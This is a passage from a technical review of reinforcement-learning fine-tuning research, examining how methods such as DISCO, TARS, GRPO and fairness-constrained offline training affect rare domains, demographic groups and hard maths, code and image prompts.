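| Inverse | 1.33 | 12.05 | 9.0 | 25% |

The logarithm had the highest average on all three models in this comparison, 0.97 points above the inverse overall. Zhou and colleagues attribute this advantage to avoiding over-correction. With inverse weights, each of the 330 prompts in a rare domain counts nine times as much as a common prompt, so the quirks of a few prompts can have a large effect.

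But about four-fifths of that advantage comes from one model, Llama3.2-1B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the three versions were within 0.12 points of one another. Llama's average depends heavily on whether the model learned to classify film reviews in a given run. Its IMDB accuracy was about 50% in some runs and over 85% in others, a difference large enough to move the five-dataset average by seven points.

The difficulty weight is an estimate of the maximum-likelihood weight $1/p$. With four answers per prompt, the weight is 4 for one success, 2 for two successes and 1.33 for three. Prompts with no successes or four successes produce no update, so the weight varies only threefold among the prompts that do produce one.

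The next table compares average accuracies over the four skewed mixtures. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that, like DISCO, omits the division by the standard deviation, so it is the closer comparison.

| Model | Untuned | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.80 | 46.17 | 47.14 | 47.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.06 | 64.97 | 64.85 | 64.91 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 43.18 | 44.28 | 44.45 | 44.60 |
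| Llama3.2-1B | 22.31 | 26.29 | 25.97 | 27.94 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 45.57 | 65.40 | 64.35 | 65.79 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.59 | 36.46 | 36.25 | 40.86 |

DISCO has the highest average for five of the six models, but its advantage is large only for Qwen3-0.6B. In that model's NQ-heavy run, DISCO reached 82.6% accuracy on IMDB and 35.7% on MATH, compared with 57.9% and 22.3% for GRPO. In the maths-heavy run, DISCO was more accurate than GRPO on ARC (48.4% compared with 40.4%) but less accurate on GSM8K (55.2% compared with 58.9%). With half as many prompts, DISCO again had the highest average in all four mixtures for this model.

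The gain on Qwen2.5-0.5B is harder to attribute to how DISCO treats rare domains. About three-quarters of it comes from MATH, where accuracy rose from 22–24% to 29–30% in every mixture, including the maths-heavy one, in which DISCO gives maths less weight relative to the other domains. Two of the four Dr. GRPO runs had the same rise without any domain weights. The model may have begun writing its answers differently.

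Without MATH, DISCO raised 9 of the 12 rare-domain scores for this model, and all 12 together rose by an average of 0.8 points. Scores in the common domains fell by an average of 0.6 points. This small trade-off is what one would expect from the weights.

Zhou and colleagues also tested each weight separately:

| Model | GRPO | Domain weight only | Difficulty weight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
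| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.17 | 45.91 | 46.05 | 47.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.97 | 64.99 | 64.73 | 64.92 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 26.29 | 26.98 | 27.88 | 27.94 |

They conclude that the two weights complement each other. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, the benefit of combining them could come from the same unexplained jump on MATH. On Llama, the difficulty weight alone gives almost all of the gain. The domain weight, the one that addresses rarity, never adds more than 0.7 points by itself.

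### A retest on rare species

In *TARS*, Park, Kim and Ro (2026) retested DISCO with three runs per method, again on fresh outputs. They used supervised training, then reinforcement learning, to teach a three-billion-parameter vision-language model to identify squirrels, damselflies and birds in photographs, and to find and identify crop pests. They treated each species as a domain and classed it as rare if it had fewer than 20 training images, or fewer than five in the bird dataset.

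Each cell below gives the score for rare species, then for all species. The pest results are F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections, and the others are accuracies in percent.

| Method | Squirrels | Damselflies | Birds | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 42.9 / 57.4 | 43.5 / 57.0 | 65.8 / 78.2 | 23.8 / 48.9 |
| GRPO | 42.1 / 59.3 | 43.0 / 57.0 | 67.9 / 79.2 | 23.5 / 49.8 |
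| DISCO | 43.7 / 60.5 | 44.9 / 58.1 | 68.5 / 79.0 | 26.3 / 48.2 |
| Balanced sampling | 52.4 / 62.0 | 47.8 / 57.5 | 71.3 / 79.3 | 31.2 / 49.6 |
| TARS | 48.4 / 62.7 | 46.4 / 59.0 | 70.7 / 79.9 | 27.7 / 50.7 |

Plain GRPO slightly lowered the score for rare species on three of the four datasets, although the overall score never fell. DISCO scored 0.6 to 2.8 points higher than GRPO on rare species across all four datasets, but its overall score was lower on two. A similar method from *QoQ-Med* (2025), designed for medical data, also improved on GRPO for rare species on all four.

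Of the methods tested, balanced sampling helped rare species most on all four datasets. It draws those species more often during GRPO training, so the model gets more attempts at each rare image while the size of each update stays the same. This may be why it worked better than enlarging a few updates.

TARS weights each species by its rarity multiplied by the supervised model's error rate on it. A rare squirrel that the model already recognises needs less help than one it usually gets wrong. On the squirrel data, Park and colleagues found that this product gave better results than rarity alone, error alone or their sum, both for rare species and for all species. At the start of reinforcement learning, 59% of the prompts for rare squirrels had both correct and wrong answers among their eight samples. The weights at first had no effect on the other 41%, whose samples were all correct or all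 wrong.

### Gaps that grow from logged decisions

The clearest evidence on logged data comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained small decision policies rather than language models. They turned classification datasets into logs. For example, a logging policy predicts a person's income bracket, and the log records only the prediction and whether it was correct. The income data have two possible predictions, while the data on drug use and exam grades have four each.

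When the logging policy guessed at random, maximising the average reward gave these results for each pair of groups:

| Data and grouping | Starting rewards | Final rewards | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 0.498 and 0.501 | 0.902 and 0.737 | 0.003 → 0.165 |
| Income, by race | 0.500 and 0.502 | 0.768 and 0.852 | 0.002 → 0.084 |
| Drug use, by gender | 0.252 and 0.231 | 0.515 and 0.426 | 0.021 → 0.089 |
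| Drug use, by education | 0.250 and 0.256 | 0.475 and 0.561 | 0.006 → 0.086 |
| Exam grade, by parents' education | 0.239 and 0.218 | 0.694 and 0.556 | 0.021 → 0.138 |

Every group gained, but some gained much more than others. The groups started with nearly equal rewards because a random guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four, whoever the person is. The starting rewards therefore don't show how easy each group was to learn about. The gaps appear once the policy starts to use information about people, which predicts the answer better for some groups than for others.

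Rarity doesn't explain the largest gap. Guo and colleagues don't give group sizes, but the overall reward on the income data was 0.792. The two groups' rewards, 0.902 and 0.737, average to that only if the group with the higher reward makes up about a third of the people. Women are about a third of this widely used dataset, so the smaller group, women, probably did better. Only about 11% of the women in it earn more than $50,000, compared with 30% of the men. A policy that predicted that nobody earns more than $50,000 would be right for 89% of women and 70% of men, a larger gap than the one training produced.

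The drug data have almost equal numbers of men and women, yet the gap between them grew to 0.089. These experiments show that maximising an average on logged data can widen gaps between groups, but they provide little evidence about how being rare affects a group.

Training can also narrow the gap between groups instead of widening it. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues used a log in which the policy made the same guess 90% of the time. In the drug data grouped by education, that guess suited one group better, so the gap started at 0.131, and training reduced it to 0.072.

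The pharmacy data contain 320,120 real records with 12 possible sending times. In the log, 73% of women and 69% of men picked up their prescriptions. Estimates from the log suggest that a policy trained to maximize the overall pickup rate would raise these figures to 80% and 73%, widening the gap from four points to seven. Messages originally went out as soon as the medicine was ready, and Guo and colleagues treat this timing as roughly random. If the timing depended on the type of medicine or the pharmacy, the estimates could be biased.

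### Limiting the gap

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to maximise the expected reward while limiting the difference between the two group rewards:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_0(\pi)-J_1(\pi)|\le\varepsilon.$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating a penalty $\delta$, which rises when the gap is larger than $\varepsilon$ and falls when it is smaller. The policy update multiplies rewards by $1-\delta$ for the group that is ahead and by $1+\delta$ for the group that is behind. Guo and colleagues cap the penalty at 0.5 because a negative weight would train the policy to do badly for one group.

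This cap limits how much the method can help a rare group. A group with 10% of the records can reach at most $0.15/(0.15+0.45)$, or 25%, of the total weight. In the earlier example where the writing assistant must use one style for everyone, the rare group needs about 36% of the weight for the assistant to adopt its preferred style, so with this cap the assistant would use the wrong style for that group.

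The method also needs an estimate of each group's reward under the new policy. Guo and colleagues use a *doubly robust* estimator:

$$\hat J_g(\pi)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi)+u_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is a reward model's prediction for the new policy's choice. The second term uses the importance weight $u_i$ to correct the model's errors on the logged choices. The estimate is right on average if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are accurate.

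The correction is noisy for small groups. Suppose the pharmacy chose among its 12 sending times at random when it collected the log, and the new policy picks one time for each patient. About one record in 12 matches the new policy's choice and gets a weight of 12. The others get zero. If 70% of patients pick up their prescriptions and the reward model is accurate, the estimate for a group of 12,000 patients has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. For a group of 120, it is about 14 points. Guo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ between 3 and 10 points, so the small group's penalty would depend mostly on noise.

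Their main results cover 15 combinations of dataset, grouping and logging policy. The constraint narrowed the gap in all 15 and brought it within the chosen limit in nine. The average reward rose in eight cases, stayed the same in one and fell in six, with the largest fall from 0.672 to 0.624. A constraint can't raise the best average a policy can reach, so the increases must come from noise or from unconstrained training that didn't reach the optimum.

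A stricter limit can reduce the average reward. On the income data grouped by gender, with the log that mostly repeats one guess, the average reward fell from 0.776 to 0.709 when $\varepsilon$ was lowered from 0.07 to 0.05. On the drug data grouped by education, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and a random log, Guo and colleagues' method had an average reward of 0.521. RobinHood, an older method that requires stronger statistical evidence that the gap is small, had an average reward of 0.137, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing.

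The average reward can also rise while the group that was ahead loses reward. With the random income log and $\varepsilon = 0.07$, the average rose from 0.792 to 0.801 and the gap shrank to 0.061. If women are a third of the people and still have the higher reward, their reward fell from 0.90 to about 0.84, while men's rose from 0.74 to about 0.78. The policy has each person's gender as an input, so it could in principle have improved its guesses for men without making them worse for women. The changes were smaller in the pharmacy data, where women's estimated pickup rate fell from 80% to 79% and men's rose from 73% to 75%.

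### What a direct test would need

A direct test would train a generative model on logged rewards and vary a group's share and difficulty independently. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), which varied the share of a minority of simulated annotators from 1% to 20%. It trained reward models on logged comparisons between pairs of outputs, then trained the language model on fresh outputs to serve the group with the lower reward. With a separate reward model for each group, the minority's score on film reviews rose steadily from 0.590 at a 1% share to 0.673 at 20%. On maths problems the score changed unevenly, from 0.239 at 1% to 0.137 at 5% and 0.317 at 15%. The groups had different preferences, and the study did not vary difficulty separately.

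To separate the effect of a small share from the effect of having few examples, researchers could keep 100 rare records and add either 900 or 9,900 common ones. The rare group's share would fall from 10% to 1% while its records stayed the same. They could then keep the share at 10% and increase both groups tenfold. They would also need to account for the number of training steps, since a fixed number of passes through a larger log gives the model more updates.

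Difficulty tends to vary with subject matter. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that ordering training text by difficulty also partly ordered it by source, with code from GitHub rated easy on all three difficulty scales. Its researchers suggest sorting by difficulty within each source. For a test on logged rewards, researchers could use the untuned model's success rate to choose easy and hard problems from the same topic. After choosing the problems, they would need to measure the starting success rate on new attempts, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time still fails four attempts in a row 24% of the time.

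Logs could also help separate a lack of good examples from the model's difficulty in learning from them. Researchers could sample many answers to the same prompts, then build one log in which 10% of the answers are correct and another in which 50% are. Because the prompts and the starting model would be identical, any difference in results would come from the number of correct answers in the log. Comparing these results with those on truly harder prompts would show how much each factor contributes.

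The test would need to compare any remedy with ordinary training. *Everything in Moderation* (2026) reports that extra supervised training weighted towards neglected domains raised 116 of 120 domain scores. But ordinary supervised training with the same mixture for every model also raised scores, and the weighted version was clearly better in only one domain.

Each condition would need several runs. If the standard deviation of a group's accuracy across runs is one point, about four runs per condition are enough to detect a two-point difference 80% of the time. If it is three points, each condition needs about 35 runs.

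Adding GRPO runs on fresh outputs, with the same starting model and prompts, would show how far results from training on fresh outputs apply to training on logged ones. These runs would need to track each domain's share of the training mixture. Many developers drop prompts whose sampled answers all earn the same reward, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) notes that this can remove more data from hard domains. It corrects for shifts in the mixture by sampling more from domains that have fallen below their intended share.

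## Maths and code training, broken down by difficulty

How much hard problems gain from reward training depends partly on how one measures the gain. Suppose training multiplies the odds of success by five on every problem. Single-attempt accuracy then rises more on an easy problem, from 50% to 83%, than on a hard one, from 1% to 4.8%. But the chance of solving the problem at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) rises more on the hard problem, from 10% to 39%, because it was already 99.9% on the easy one.

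Some of the disagreement between the studies below comes from this choice of measure. Five of them cover training on fresh outputs, mostly on maths problems, and the sixth covers training a code model on logged data.

### Small gains on hard maths problems

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, using GRPO with 16 fresh answers per problem in each round. Afterwards they estimated the model's success rate on each problem from 64 answers, dropped the problems it never solved, and sorted the rest into subsets by success rate. They then trained a new model on each subset. Only the models trained on easier subsets improved much. Those trained only on hard problems barely got better at them, even after longer training.

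Part of this result follows from sorting the problems by their success rates after training, since a problem that ends at 10% cannot have gained more than 10 percentage points. The separate runs are better evidence, but their hard subsets consist of problems that were still hard after an earlier training run. The study also has only one run per setting.

The harder subsets had shorter gradients, as the theory predicts for low success rates. Nguyen and colleagues add another explanation, which is that reward training hardly changes the features a model learned earlier. They approximate the tuned model's raw scores for the next token, $z_\theta$, by a straight-line extrapolation from the untuned model's parameters $\theta_0$:

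$$z_\theta(x) \approx z_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta z_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

For four public models tuned by reinforcement learning, the KL divergence between the real model and this approximation was 0.04 to 0.13. For two supervised models it was 13 and 18, though these public models differ in many ways besides the training method. A model that stays this close to its starting point, as the reinforcement learning models did, should learn slowly when a problem needs features it doesn't have.

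A small experiment with handwritten digits supports this idea. Nguyen and colleagues pre-trained a classifier on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then fine-tuned it using GRPO with a reward of 1 for naming the right digit. The more skewed the pre-training data, the longer the classifier took to master the rare digits during fine-tuning.

Hard problems were still useful to train on. The next table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in 128 attempts, for Qwen and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

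| Training problems | Qwen, OlympiadBench | Qwen, Minerva | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, OlympiadBench | Llama, Minerva | Llama, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 | – | – | – |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

Training only on hard problems beat training on all problems in every column. Its advantage over the untuned model is doubtful, since the 1.1-point gain on OlympiadBench is about seven problems, and Llama got worse on two of the three test sets. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only Qwen run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more of the problems the untuned model never solved. But it also stopped solving some easier ones, and its overall pass@128 fell.

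### Solvable problems that drop out of reach

Many other models can no longer solve some problems they could solve before fine-tuning. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public models trained on fresh outputs with their untuned versions. It counts a question as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and allows 1,024 to 16,384 attempts depending on the test set (256 for OLMo). The questions cover maths, science, code, logic and facts, but OLMo was tested only on maths.

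| Tuned model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

If tuning had changed nothing, random variation would produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL had 175 losses and 48 gains, a far larger imbalance than chance would be likely to produce. The differences for Phi-4 and OLMo could easily be due to chance.

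These losses can occur alongside large gains in single-attempt accuracy. On a graph-colouring task, ProRL raised this accuracy from 12% to 96%, and the tuned and untuned models both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the tuned model solved only 30% of the questions, compared with 40% for the untuned model.

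The number of problems a model can no longer solve can also grow during training. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and gave it 256 attempts at each OlympiadBench problem. After 30 steps, the model solved 13 problems it hadn't solved before training, but failed 22 it had solved before. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data, with eight fresh outputs per problem in each pass. They also tested the model on 976 problems from three other test sets. Before training, it failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems and solved the other 711 at least once. After two passes, it solved 70 of the 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152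 of the 711.

A problem can go from no successes to one by chance, even if the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how often all of a problem's successes would fall in the later of two sets of 256 attempts by chance. The probability is 50% for a single success and 3% for five. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had a single success and only three had five or more, so the evidence that the model learned to solve new problems is fairly weak. The evidence that it lost the ability to solve others is stronger, because the untuned model had succeeded at least five times on 32 of the lost problems.

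Chen and colleagues think the cause is overtraining on problems the model can already solve. For $k=256$, the factor $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ in the gradient of pass@k is 256 at $p=0$ but almost zero at $p=1/8$. At $p=1/8$, pass@256 is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1, so more training on such a problem cannot noticeably raise it, but still changes parameters that other problems depend on. During the run, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%.

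To test this explanation, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight outputs failed. GRPO subtracts each problem's mean reward, which leaves no training signal when every output fails. They instead gave each failure a reward of −1 and did not subtract the mean, so each update made the sampled wrong answers less likely. This raised pass@256 above the untuned model's on the harder test sets, whereas updating only on problems with more successes lowered it.

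Some of the problems with no successes were solvable. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 66% of the time, even though pass@256 is almost exactly 1. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from preserving the model's existing ability to solve some of these problems.

Stopping early also helped. On the two test sets where the losses were clearest, continuing training from 5 to 20 passes raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. A user of the writing assistant sees only one draft, so they would hardly notice this loss.

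### Collapse onto a wrong answer

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, examined whether such losses mean that training harms performance on hard problems in general. The main comparison uses public models trained on fresh outputs, with 128 attempts at each of 1,060 competition problems. It allows answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, because a shorter limit can distort the result by cutting off answers, which then count as wrong. On another set of problems, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of answers from the untuned version of DeepScaleR-1.5B but only 12.2% from the tuned version. On that set, the untuned model overtook the tuned one at large numbers of attempts under the longer limit but not under the shorter one.

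The table below shows the changes in the main comparison, with pass rates in percentage points. The last two columns count problems that went from no successes to at least one, or from at least one to none.

| Tuned model | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 22 | 14 |
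| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 21 | 22 |

Pass@128 shows a statistically clear decline for the two smaller models but not for either larger one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found net losses for both larger models, but they used different questions and usually thousands of attempts. Some losses may show up at 4,096 attempts but not at 128.

Yang then compared each problem's success rate before tuning, $p$, with its success rate afterwards, $q$, by fitting

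$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + a.$$

At $b=1$, every problem's log-odds rise by the same amount, as they do at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. If $b$ is above 1, harder problems gain less than easier ones and may get worse. Equally hard problems can respond very differently to training. After allowing for this, Yang estimated $b$ at 0.96 for DeepScaleR and 0.84 for ProRL, so hard problems gained slightly more in log-odds, on average, than easy ones. A simpler fit without this allowance gave 1.24 and 1.81, which would suggest that training neglects hard problems. The average gain excludes a separate group of problems whose success rate drops to zero. With that group included, the very hardest problems did slightly worse than before training.

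Two problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination show how large the differences can be. The untuned model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, it solved one problem 105 times and never solved the other.

Yang's explanation is that training sharpens the distribution of answers as well as rewarding correct ones. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 10% on each of two problems. On the first, a single wrong answer has the other 90%, while on the second, 90 wrong answers have 1% each. Sharpening both distributions, for example by squaring every probability and rescaling, cuts the correct answer to about 1% on the first problem and raises it to about 53% on the second. A strong enough reward could reverse the fall on the first problem, but fresh training can only reward answers the model still samples.

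The lost problems fit this description. On the 33 problems that each of the smaller models lost, over 99% of the tuned model's attempts ended normally with an answer. The most common wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the model could still solve. Half the time, it was also the untuned model's most common mistake. When Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine lost problems, it reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts.

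Some of the lost problems may have been lost by chance, without a collapse in their success rate. If a problem's success rate stays at 1 in 128, all 128 attempts will still fail 37% of the time. Yang also reports that removing the 33 lost problems turns the decline in pass@128 into a gain, but this is true by arithmetic, because the gained problems are then the only ones whose outcome changed.

Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in two ways and tested it on 3,000 new problems. GRPO on fresh outputs raised pass@1 by about 23 points, while supervised training on reference solutions raised it by 12 points. But with 4,096 attempts per problem, four GRPO versions each solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the untuned model, while the supervised version solved 24 more. The supervised model's lead is statistically clear. The GRPO deficits at 4,096 attempts could be due to chance, although one version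 was clearly behind at about 800 attempts.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues found a similar contrast with a larger model. On OlympiadBench, the model gained 49 problems and lost 25 after supervised training, but gained 25 and lost 61 after DAPO on the same dataset. Supervised training on fixed correct answers is close to reward-weighted fine-tuning on a log with many successes, so fine-tuning on such a log may also lose fewer problems than fresh training.

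### Which prompts are unlearnable?

Yulin Chen, He He and Chen Zhao reported in 2026 that the model hardly improves on some prompts even though it occasionally answers them correctly, and called these prompts unlearnable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined the finding with Qwen2.5-0.5B, running GRPO five times on 1,023 MATH prompts and sampling eight new outputs each time a prompt came up.

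The success rate on the "unlearnable" prompts did rise, by 4.2 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11.2 for prompts that the earlier study had labelled learnable and 38.0 for easy ones. A direct comparison of the first and last checkpoints showed a larger gain on the "unlearnable" prompts, of 12 to 13 points in every run.

Deciding which prompts belonged on the list was much harder. Chakma and colleagues began with 292 prompts that a reference model solved in at most 10% of 128 attempts. The earlier study had excluded prompts that never earned a reward during training, since a model cannot learn from successes it never has. Excluding prompts that earned no reward in at least one of the five runs left 74, while excluding only those that earned no reward in all five left 228. Lists based on single runs had between 145 and 150 prompts.

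By a rough calculation, the choice of rule makes a large difference. Each prompt came up about seven times per run, for a total of about 54 outputs. A prompt whose success rate stayed at 1% would have no successes in 58% of runs. The first rule would then exclude it 98.7% of the time, and the second only 7% of the time. More runs would increase the difference between the two lists. When Chakma and colleagues later tested the model with 128 attempts per prompt, it solved 116 of the 218 prompts that the first rule had removed.

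Even a simple rule for identifying hard prompts, such as a success rate of at most 10%, gives an unstable list when the number of attempts is small. Chakma and colleagues measure the overlap between two lists as the number of prompts on both divided by the number on either. Two sets of 32 attempts from the same model gave an overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.75 between separately trained models, so most of the apparent difference between training runs was sampling noise. Chakma and colleagues estimate that eight attempts per prompt give an overlap of 0.63, and that reaching 0.90 would take about 242. These figures depend on how many prompts lie near the threshold, so another dataset would need its own estimate.

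The noise also affects explanations of slow learning. Chen, He and Zhao found that the gradients of unlearnable prompts were less similar to one another than those of easy prompts, and suggested that the model represents unlearnable prompts badly. But averaging a gradient over few correct answers makes it noisier, so it looks less similar to others. In Chakma and colleagues' data, the gradients of easy prompts were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those of unlearnable prompts. Using 11 correct answers for every prompt reduced the ratio to 1.5. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had that many correct answers, and these were probably the easier ones.

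A shortage of useful samples doesn't fully explain the slow learning either. An unlearnable prompt had both correct and wrong answers in an average of 2.1 training steps per run, compared with 3.1 for a learnable prompt and 5.3 for an easy one. Yet 35 of the 156 prompts on the original list had at least as many such steps as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. The researchers had not stored the model's answers, so they couldn't check whether the correct ones came from sound reasoning or lucky guesses.

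Unreliable labels may do little damage if developers only use them to choose training data. Chakma and colleagues removed two lists of hard prompts, one accounting for 5% of the usable training signal and the other for 28%. The resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one point, which is too little for the experiment to measure reliably.

### Training on programmers' submissions

Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained entirely on logged data from CodeNet, a collection of about 14 million programs that people had submitted as solutions to about 4,000 programming problems. The logging policy was therefore the human programmers, who could solve many problems that the model could not.

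They used only the Python programs and kept at most 50 correct ones per problem, because the number of solutions per problem varies widely, up to 27,000. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test, −0.1 if it gave a wrong result, −0.5 if it ran too long, −0.6 if it crashed and −1 if it did not compile.

Each training step used four programs for the same problem, at least one correct and one incorrect, so problems with no correct program were dropped. The first version used RLOO, which scores each program by its reward minus the mean reward of the other three. The second used GRPO's score. The third used the exponential of GRPO's score, which gave incorrect programs a positive weight too, but a smaller one than correct programs. None of the versions used importance weights, and the probability of the crowd writing a particular program was unknown.

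The test problems came from APPS+, which sorts them into introductory, interview and competition levels. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code model with seven billion parameters, had these results in percent:

| Training | Introductory, pass@1 | Introductory, pass@10 | Interview, pass@1 | Interview, pass@10 | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 4.50 | 11.90 | 7.01 | 25.70 | 1.42 | 8.22 |
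| Supervised | 9.21 | 16.50 | 11.30 | 30.30 | 1.38 | 6.29 |
| RLOO | 6.98 | 13.80 | 10.31 | 27.80 | 2.06 | 8.04 |
| GRPO's score | 7.72 | 14.70 | 12.14 | 30.20 | 2.67 | 11.54 |
| Exponential | 7.14 | 15.10 | 11.09 | 30.30 | 2.38 | 9.97 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training on logs helps most on the hardest problems. On competition problems, training with GRPO's score raised pass@1 by 88% and pass@10 by 40%, while supervised training lowered both. But the 88% is a relative gain from a very low starting point. In percentage points, pass@1 rose least on competition problems, by 1.3, compared with 3.2 on introductory problems and 5.1 on interview problems. The relative gains on those two levels were 72% and 73%, not far below 88%.

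The level names are also misleading for this model. Introductory problems were harder than interview problems, judging by how often the model solved them before training, with either one attempt or ten.

The gains look most similar when measured as changes in the odds of success. Each figure below is the odds after training divided by the odds before.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
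|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| GRPO's score | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.90 |
| Exponential | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Supervised | 2.15 | 1.69 | 0.97 |

The logistic example, in which a single parameter $\theta$ equals the log-odds of success, helps to explain the first two rows. Training on a correct output pushes $\theta$ up by $1-p$ times the output's score. Training on a wrong output with a negative score also pushes it up, by $p$ times the size of the score. The scores in each set of four programs add up to zero, so if $S$ is the total of the positive scores, the total of the negative ones is $-S$ and

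$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = S(1-p) + S\,p = S.$$

The model's own success rate cancels out, so if every problem has a similar mix of correct and incorrect programs in the log, the log-odds rise equally fast for easy and hard problems. When the model instead trains on its own fresh outputs, $S$ is small on hard problems because almost every output is wrong.

This explanation is incomplete. The example leaves out the different rewards for different kinds of failure, and the table compares averages over test problems that were not in the log. The example also predicts nearly equal gains from supervised training at such low success rates, but supervised training doubled the odds on introductory problems and did not improve them on competition problems. The model may have learned something about hard problems from incorrect programs that it did not learn from correct ones alone.

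Different methods worked best for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, which solved almost none of the problems before training. On interview problems, RLOO raised pass@1 from 0.06% to 0.12%, GRPO's score to 0.59%, supervised training to 1.87% and the exponential version to 2.15%. The last two mostly imitate programs, and perhaps worked best because the small model first had to learn what a complete solution looks like. No method raised pass@1 above 0.2% on competition problems.

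The 7B model didn't improve on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, but it already solved 64% of them. The study gives single scores without error bars, so small differences between the training methods may be noise. Each run took less than 30 hours on one graphics processor, which may be too short to show the collapse that Le Roux and colleagues saw when they trained on logged failures.

### When hard prompts fall behind, stagnate or catch up

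In nearly all of these experiments, including the one on logged code, hard prompts gain fewer percentage points than easier ones. When training uses fresh outputs, one cause is that the model has few successes to learn from on hard prompts. Methods that give more weight to prompts with low success rates can reduce this problem. Measured in log-odds, hard prompts can improve as much as easier ones on average, as they did in Yang's comparison. But if a prompt's success rate rises from 1% to 5%, a user who sees one answer will still get a wrong one 95% of the time.

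Stagnation is most likely when the training data contain no correct answer. When training uses freshly sampled answers, this can happen because the model could never solve the prompt or because it has collapsed onto a wrong answer. The second cause should matter less when training uses a log that contains a correct answer, since that answer stays in the data even after the model stops producing it.

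Hard prompts have the best chance of catching up with easy ones when the data contain equal numbers of correct answers to both. In the logistic example, this would cut the hard prompt's handicap on logged data from a factor of 118 to about 4. CodeNet is probably closer to this balance than a model's own log would be, because people wrote the answers. DART-Math also moved toward it by collecting more solutions to hard problems.

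The writing assistant's log is less balanced because the assistant wrote the drafts itself. Users' corrections would help most if users repaired the worst drafts instead of abandoning them and writing the grant application elsewhere.

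## Image generation, broken down by type of prompt

In the maths and code experiments, hard prompts usually gained fewer percentage points than easy ones. Image generators, however, often improve most on the kinds of prompt they handled worst before tuning. This is partly because researchers choose the training prompts with those kinds in mind and can check the images automatically.

### How benchmarks sort image prompts

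*GenEval* (2023) is a test with 553 short prompts in six categories: a single object, two objects, counting (four knives), colours, position (one object to the left of another) and attribute binding, where each object must have the colour the prompt gives it (a black kite and a green bear). An object detector, a program that finds and names the things in a picture, checks every element of the prompt, and the image passes only if all of them are right. *GenEval* compared these verdicts with 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images.

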